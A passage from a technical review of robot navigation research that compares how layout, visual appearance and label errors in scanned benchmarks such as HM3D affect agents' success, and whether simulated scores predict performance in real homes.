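The table also shows an effect of layout. Agents trained in Gibson beat agents trained in MP3D even in MP3D's own test buildings, by 0.14 for agents using depth. Savva and colleagues attribute this to Gibson's smaller buildings and shorter episodes, which let an untrained agent find rewards by chance sooner. That fits the SceneBloom result, where agents also learned more from simple houses than from real ones in the same collection as the test scenes.

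### A drone in two versions of the same room

Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, changed the appearance of 30 cluttered rooms but kept every obstacle in place. Their drone flies to a known goal using an event camera, whose pixels signal only changes in brightness, so a moving camera registers mostly edges. They had trained the policy on events computed directly from the outlines of 3D shapes, with no texture on the walls.

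One version of each room had bare surfaces under a single directional light. The other looked like a sports hall, with floor markings, wall panels and bands of windows in diffuse light. The share of pixels carrying a signal was 25% in the bare rooms and 54% in the textured ones, compared with 15% in training.

| Policy | Successes in bare rooms (of 30) | Successes in textured rooms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
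| Depth images | 30 | 29 |
| Events, trained on outlines only | 25 | 21 |
| Events, trained for a day on rendered images | 12 | 16 |

The outline-trained policy fell from 83% to 70%, and Ou and colleagues attribute this to texture because the depth policy hardly changed in the same rooms. The drop is weak evidence because it amounts to four flights out of 30. Its standard error is about 11 points if the flights are independent, and the policy trained on rendered events gained four flights in the textured rooms. The depth policy's result is stronger evidence. The rooms and obstacles were new to it, and neither the new shapes nor the new surfaces hurt its performance. However, the simulator gave it perfect depth values, which no real sensor provides.

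### How much depends on the encoder

How much of an obstacle appearance is depends on the network that processes the images. Suomela and colleagues had a robot follow routes shown as a series of photographs, in lighting that had changed since the photographs were taken. Their policy, which uses a frozen Theia encoder, completed all 12 runs, and three older policies completed none. On open routes without a lighting change, their policy and ViNT, one of the older policies, had each completed 11 of 12 runs. On one easy route photographed in dim light, ViNT succeeded only when the light was equally dim during the run.

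The appearance of the training images can decide whether a policy transfers. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid robot learned to open doors whose surfaces varied while their shapes stayed the same. It succeeded 81% to 86% of the time in unseen scenes after training with every available material and changing light, but 5% to 20% of the time after training with plain grey surfaces. Opening a door differs from searching a house, though, because the robot starts with the door in front of it.

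*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) roughly separates the effects of layout and appearance for a mobile warehouse robot trained in a digital copy of the site where it would later work. Averaged over four real scenarios, training in the copy with photorealistic images gave 91.7% success, compared with 65.3% for NVIDIA's general navigation policy. Photorealism accounted for 8.8 percentage points of the gain. The other 17.5 or so came from training in the copy at all, which taught the policy about the building but probably also about the particular robot.

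The codebook study by Eftekhar and colleagues comes closest to separating the effects of appearance and layout on finding objects in scans. They retrained either only the layers that interpret CLIP's output or everything except CLIP. If their agents' zero-shot scores on HM3D were near the 12.5% of Khanna and colleagues' agent, retraining only those layers produced about nine tenths of the gain from the broader retraining for the agent with the codebook, and about half for the agent without it. Both figures are rough estimates of the effect of appearance, because the retrained layers could also have learned something about scanned layouts over 200 million steps.

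Map-building agents show a smaller version of the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also tried the detectors they compared in five Gibson homes with an agent that heads for the edge of the explored area. Fine-tuning the agent's detector on Gibson images raised success from 71.2% to 79.9%, with the search rule and the buildings unchanged. This 8.7-point gain is more than three times what sensible furniture added for the SceneBloom policy, although the two tests used different homes and detectors.

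The task matters as much as the encoder. A robot with good depth sensing and a known goal position is barely affected by changes in appearance or by most new layouts. A robot searching for an object needs visual information both to recognise the goal and to guess which room might hold it. As its perception improves, weaknesses in its search become more apparent. The trouble that Gemini and Uni-NaVid had with distant goals in ProcTHOR is evidence that search is difficult, but not that unfamiliar floor plans make it worse, because a long route to an unseen goal is hard even in a building from the training set.

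### The missing crossing

Separating the effects of appearance and layout requires testing the same homes in two visual styles and the same styles on two kinds of floor plan. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this design in *Habitat-GS*. They added Gaussian splatting to Habitat and trained PointGoal agents with colour and depth cameras in 100 HM3D meshes, 100 splatted scenes, or a mixture of the two, for 50 million steps in each case.

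| Training scenes | Success in 20 mesh scenes | Success in 20 splatted scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meshes | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| 100 splatted scenes | 53.0% | 70.7% |
| 50 of each | 61.8% | 78.1% |

Two agents each trained on only one kind of scene, meshes or splatted scenes, and each beat the other on the kind it had trained on, by 6.0 and 9.4 points. But the team used different buildings for the meshes and the splatted scenes to test generalisation, so these margins don't separate the effect of appearance from that of layout. The agent trained only on splatted scenes was also still learning when its training ended at 50 million steps.

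A full crossing would test one agent in four sets of homes. Let $S_{gr}$ be its success rate with a generated layout and a real appearance, and name the other three in the same way, with the layout first. The total fall from generated to real homes then splits into two parts:

$$S_{gg}-S_{rr} = (S_{gg}-S_{rg}) + (S_{rg}-S_{rr})$$

We can divide the drop in success from generated to real homes between layout and appearance by changing one and then the other, but the split may depend on which changes first. Suppose an agent scores 80% in generated homes and 12% in real ones, about what Khanna and colleagues found. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that it scores 50% with only the layout changed and 25% with only the appearance changed. Changing the layout first attributes 30 points to layout and 38 to appearance, while changing the appearance first attributes 13 to layout and 55 to appearance.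 The splits differ because an agent that can't recognise a bed already fails most of the time, so an odd floor plan can lower its score only a little. Averaging them gives 21.5 points for layout and 46.5 for appearance, and the gap between the two splits is worth reporting too.

Each pair of homes should share starts, goals and walls, so that differences between buildings cancel. With 2,000 episodes in each of the four sets, the gap between two scores would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points, small enough to detect effects of this size. Training agents in all four kinds of home as well, three times each, would take 12 runs. Ideally, the comparison should include both a camera-based agent and a map-building one, because the evidence so far suggests that the larger obstacle differs between them.

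Building the homes for this test is harder than running it. Homes with real layouts and a generated look are feasible, since Phone2Proc's generator already fills a scanned floor plan with ProcTHOR furniture, and HM3D's labels could supply the object positions. The objects' shapes would change along with their surfaces, so a careful test would treat shape as a third factor. Homes with generated layouts and a real look are harder to build because a scan is a single mesh, with no separate sofa to move into a ProcTHOR living room. A video model can make simulated images look like photographs, as DemoFoundry did for a robot arm at a table, but in a house the redrawn sofa would have to look the same from the doorway, from the kitchen, and when the robot returns 300 steps later.

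## Do scores on scans predict success in real homes?

Scores on scans have predicted success in real homes fairly well for agents that search using a map of labelled objects, but poorly for agents that steer directly from camera images. This matters because nearly every zero-shot result on "real" scenes comes from scans such as HM3D. Trials on a physical robot are slow, so few teams have tested the same agents in both scans and homes.

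### Three agents in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three agents in six homes they had not seen before. The modular agent, SemExp, used a search policy trained in Gibson scans. The classical agent used the same detector, map and planner but always headed for the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end agent, Habitat-Web, had learned from 80,000 human demonstrations to turn images directly into movements.

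All three agents ran on Stretch, a light wheeled robot with a colour and depth camera. The team used its laser scanner only to locate the robot and detect collisions. Each agent attempted the same 60 episodes with HM3D's six goals, and succeeded if it stopped within 1 m of the goal with at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. The experiments took 45 hours. For comparison, the team used 1,093 HM3D episodes that did not require changing floors.

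| Agent | HM3D scans | Real homes | Real successes (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 48 |
| Modular | 81% | 90% | 54 |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% | 14 |

The modular, end-to-end and classical agents perform about equally well in scans. In real homes, the modular agent beat the end-to-end one by 67 points, far more than chance would explain. Its 10-point lead over the classical agent is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the benefit of learning where to search is much less certain. The end-to-end agent often saw its goal but failed to stop near it, or kept returning to rooms it had already visited.

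The scores in the fall from 77% to 23% come from two different policies, though. Before visiting all six homes, the team tested four versions of the end-to-end agent in one home, with ten episodes each.

| Version | Training camera | Segmentation network trained on | Policy training | HM3D scans | One real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benchmark's | simulated images | demonstrations, then rewards | 77% | 0% |
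| 2 | robot's | simulated images | demonstrations, then rewards | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | robot's | real photographs | demonstrations, then rewards | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | robot's | real photographs | demonstrations only | 48% | 30% |

The 77% success rate on scans belongs to version 1, but version 4 was the one tested in the six homes. Version 4 fell from 48% on scans to 23% in those homes, losing about half its success rate, while version 1 had no successes in the one home where it ran. The four versions' ranking in reality was roughly the reverse of their ranking on scans. Ten episodes are too few to draw much from the difference between 0 and 3 successes, but they are enough to show that none of the four came near the 90% that the modular agent reached in the same home.

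The team also scanned that home with the kind of camera used for HM3D. In this replica, every agent scored within 3 points of its HM3D score. The home was therefore not unusually hard, and the drop in scores came from moving from the scan to the real building.

### Different images, different failures

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end agent's collapse to the difference between simulated and real images. They tested this with segmentation networks, which mark the objects in a picture, and scored them by average precision. A marked object counted as correct if its region and the true one shared at least half of their combined area. A network trained on real images scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones.

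An end-to-end policy faces this gap between scans and real homes at every step. The modular agent's search policy receives only the agent's floor map, which looks much the same whether the agent detected a bed in a scan or in a real bedroom. Engineers can also replace the agent's detector without retraining its other parts.

The second cause is that agents fail for different reasons in scans and in real homes. Of the modular agent's six failures in homes, three came from noise in the depth camera, which can make a doorway look blocked on the map, two came from reflections in televisions, and one was a failure to explore. These sensor problems don't occur in HM3D, because the simulator supplies perfect depth.

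In the scans, 18.6% of the modular agent's episodes failed. Recognition errors accounted for 10.1 percentage points, faults in the mesh for 5.5, and poor exploration for 3.0. A blurred or incomplete reconstruction can make an object unrecognisable, and a faulty mesh can narrow a passage so much that the planner gets stuck. Real homes have neither defect, which helps explain why this agent did better there.

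Recognition errors do happen in real homes, however. They caused three of the classical agent's 60 episodes to fail, but none of the modular agent's, although both agents used the same detector.

A modular agent also did worse on a robot in more recent trials. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) tested an agent on Spot, a four-legged robot, in 66 trials on a university floor. The agent succeeded in 45.5% of them, compared with 53.9% in HM3D. The 8.4-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. In two trials an operator stopped the robot as it tried to walk through glass, and in five it entered off-limits areas. Without those seven trials, its success rate was 50.8%.

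These scores are close partly by luck, since the tests were different. Chua and colleagues used eleven kinds of goal instead of six, and success ranged from 75% for large objects such as fridges to 28% for small ones such as marker pens. They also had to lower the detector's confidence thresholds, because motion blur made it miss objects as large as wheelie bins.

### What faulty labels do to a score

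The 81% for the modular agent in scans is not what the benchmark's own scoring gives. The same agent has four quite different scores, depending on what counts:

| Episodes | Success |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 HM3D episodes, scored automatically | 53.9% |
| The 1,093 with start and goal on the first floor | 67.1% |
| The same 1,093, with credit for reaching unlabelled goals | 81.4% |
| 60 episodes in real homes | 90% |

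The third row adds 157 episodes in which the agent reached an object of the right kind that the annotators had not labelled as one. Gervet and colleagues found these in runs with perfect recognition and a limit of 2,000 steps instead of 500. The agent would probably have missed some of them under normal conditions, so 81.4% is probably a little high. Even so, stairs and missing labels changed the score by more than 20 points without any change in the agent.

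The share of failures caused by missing labels varies widely in other studies. In a manual review of 592 failed HM3D episodes, *PIRLNav* (2023) attributes 27% to missing labels, 21% to stairs and 9% to faults in the walkable surface. Khanna and colleagues examined 100 failures of their HSSD-trained agent after fine-tuning and blamed missing labels for only 6, compared with 33 for poor exploration and 14 for a goal on another floor. An agent that explores badly reaches fewer objects, labelled or not, so the share of failures due to missing labels probably depends on how good the agent is.

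According to *FOM-Nav* (2025), the second version of the HM3D benchmark has better labels, but its success rule still counts some agents as failures after they reach their goal. *MarvisNav* (2026) describes a manual check of all 1,000 episodes in that version, which found 52 with broken geometry, wrong labels or no reachable goal, so a perfect agent would score about 95%.

Human scores show a similar pattern. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one person played 100 episodes of each version using the same camera view as the agents. On version 1 the person scored 85% under the usual rule and 97% when stopping with the goal in view also counted. On version 2 the scores were 89% and 93%. The best of the fourteen general-purpose models tested on version 1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 81% and 94% under the same two rules, so a good part of the remaining gap to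 100% on that version now comes from the scoring.

Wrong labels can also raise a score. To clean the SceneBloom test, Liu and colleagues checked every labelled goal in images rendered from where an agent could stop, and dropped 233 episodes. In 86 of these, no goal was correctly labelled, so an agent could not succeed by finding the requested object. The other 147 each had at least one wrong goal, such as a wine cooler labelled as a refrigerator. The team finalized the list of episodes before scoring any policy on it.

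Dropping the faulty episodes raised the success rate of the policy with no further training only from 48.3% (417 of 864 episodes) to 49.5% (312 of 631). The rise was small because the policy had succeeded in 105 of the 233 dropped episodes, or 45%. Some of these successes were genuine, because many of the dropped episodes also had a correct goal. Others may have come from stopping at a wrongly labelled object. On average, the wrongly scored failures and successes nearly cancelled out.

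The effects of faulty episodes do not cancel out in every comparison. Removing those episodes moved the policy trained further on scans from slightly behind the original policy to slightly ahead of it, though both gaps are within the noise. *StopWatch* (2026) describes an independent audit of the same benchmark that removed 23% of episodes. The audit also merged 2,408 object names into 540, because an agent sent to find a couch had been marked as failing if it stopped at one labelled "sofa".

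### Correlating a building with its scan

A simulator can be wrong about every score and still be useful if it ranks agents correctly. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, turned this idea into a test. They ran the same agents in a building and in its scan, then correlated the scores. If agent $i$ scores $x_i$ in the scan and $y_i$ in the building, the correlation is

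$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all agents. Suppose three agents score 80%, 70% and 60% in the scan and 50%, 40% and 30% in the building. The correlation is 1, although each agent lost 30 points. A developer could safely choose the best agent from the scan but could not tell a customer how often it would work.

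Researchers placed tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room in three arrangements and scanned each arrangement in about ten minutes. Nine PointGoal agents, trained in Gibson scans with different sensors and simulator settings, ran 405 episodes on a LoCoBot and 405 in the scans. Under the 2019 Habitat challenge settings, the correlation between scan and robot scores was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nearly every agent succeeded in almost all of its scan episodes, but success rates on the robot varied widely.

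One reason was a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. When an agent hit a wall at an angle, Habitat let it slide along the surface, and agents had learned to use this to cut corners through space that a robot cannot enter. A LoCoBot stops when it touches a wall. Kadian and colleagues tested the simulator with and without sliding and with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. Simulated and real scores matched best without sliding or noise, with correlations of 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. Of 36 pairs of agents, the number whose order differed between the scan and the real room fell from 9 to 5.

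These figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose the settings that gave the best correlation for these nine agents in this room. Even without that problem, a rough 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, because there were only nine agents. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) also objects that the room was very simple, with large boxes, an even floor and no doors.

Deleting 5% of the triangles in the scan's mesh lowered the correlation by 23%. HM3D's scans have many small defects of this kind.

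HM3D also doesn't include a scan of the home where the robot will work. Data from Kadian and colleagues allow a rough check of whether scores in scans of other buildings predict real performance, because their nine agents also ran in scanned Gibson homes. The correlation between the agents' SPL on the robot and in those homes was 0.74 with sliding on and 0.24 with sliding off, the opposite of the pattern in the scan of the robot's test room. Three agents that had trained with sliding did well on the robot but poorly in the Gibson homes once sliding was off. With so few agents, neither correlation is reliable, but a setting that makes scores in a scan predict performance in the scanned building apparently may not help predict performance in a different building.

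The same calculation for the six agents that Gervet and colleagues tested in one home gives a correlation of about 0.41 between success in HM3D and success in the home. The correlation is low because the classical and modular agents scored about 80% in scans and 90% in the home, while the end-to-end agent that did best in scans scored 77% there and 0% in the home. Scan scores were a good guide to success in the home only if one knew the type of agent.

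Gervet and colleagues also report a correlation for each agent across the ten episodes, including 0.70 for the modular agent. These values don't seem to be correlations, because version 1 has a value of 0.20 although it failed every real episode, and a correlation is undefined when one set of outcomes never varies. The 0.20 equals the share of episodes in which version 1 had the same outcome in the scan and in the home. If 0.70 is also such a share, it shows no agreement beyond chance, because two unrelated sets of outcomes with success rates of 80% and 90% would match 74% of the time.

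### A synthetic benchmark that predicts real results

The strongest recent correlation between simulated scores and real-world success comes from *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), whose scenes are not scans. It includes over 230,000 indoor scenes, among them the AI2-iTHOR rooms, ProcTHOR houses and scenes planned by a language model. Its benchmark has eight tasks, including navigating to an object, picking things up and opening doors.

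For picking, they compared policies' success in simulation with their success in 752 real trials from RoboArena, which pools evaluations from many laboratories. The correlation was 0.96, and the rank correlation was 0.98. The policies came largely from the π family and had trained mostly on real data, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar to them. The simulator still ranked them in nearly the same order as the real trials, which is good evidence that a test scene can be useful without being photographic.

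The 0.96 correlation comes from a narrow task in which a fixed arm had to lift an object by at least 1 cm, and the real trials counted partial successes. For opening and closing drawers and cabinets, the correlations were positive but uncertain because there were fewer real trials. Kim and colleagues also tested two navigation policies in simulation but don't report how those scores correlate with real runs, so the 0.96 is not evidence about navigation tasks such as finding a bed.

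Rankings also depended on details of the test. The older π0 came within a point of the newer π0.5 when the phrasing was common in π0's training data, but trailed by 14 points with other wording. The correlation also doesn't measure the level of success, as the three agents above show.

*X2Real* (2026) reports weaker correlations between simulated and real results on digital copies of eight real manipulation tasks, 0.74 for success and 0.84 for a score that credits partial progress. It compares one policy's results across tasks, so it tests how well simulation predicts which tasks are hard, but not which policy is better.

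### What a low HM3D score means for a robot

A zero-shot score of 9% in HM3D is good evidence that an agent cannot handle HM3D's images and buildings. Faulty labels cannot explain the score, because other agents find their goals in more than half of the same episodes under the same faulty scoring rules. Giving credit for reaching unlabelled goals added 14 points for a modular agent that explored well, and it would add less for an agent that seldom gets near a goal.

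A low score on scans does not necessarily mean that an agent would fail in a real home. Some HM3D failures come from smeared objects and broken floors that a home does not have. Others come from stairs, which a wheeled robot could not climb. *BeliefMapNav* (2025) attributes 37% of its agent's failures in HM3D to goals on another floor. In the Phone2Proc trials, the ordinary ProcTHOR agent succeeded in about a third of its runs in real buildings, several times its rate in HM3D, though it had extra preparation for the robot and was tested in different places.

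The end-to-end versions showed that a high score in scans does not guarantee success in a home either. Zhou and colleagues report that their general-purpose models, which nearly matched a person in HM3D, had trouble keeping track of a physical robot's body, the results of its movements and the space around it.

Artist-designed scenes avoid several of the problems with scans. Their objects are complete and their labels come with the models, so an agent rarely fails because of a hole or a missing label. They are good for testing how well an agent searches, but poor for testing whether it can handle a real camera, because their images are clean and their depth is perfect. HSSD is the best candidate for testing agents trained in ProcTHOR, since the other designed sets share ProcTHOR's furniture or renderer.

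Nobody has run the correlation test on both HSSD and HM3D, so it is unknown whether HSSD predicts real success better. One way to find out would be to test nine varied agents, including PoliFormer and some trained on ProcTHOR, in six real homes, in a scan and a designer's copy of each home, and in HM3D and HSSD. Running 60 real episodes per agent would take 135 hours in total at the pace of Gervet and colleagues.
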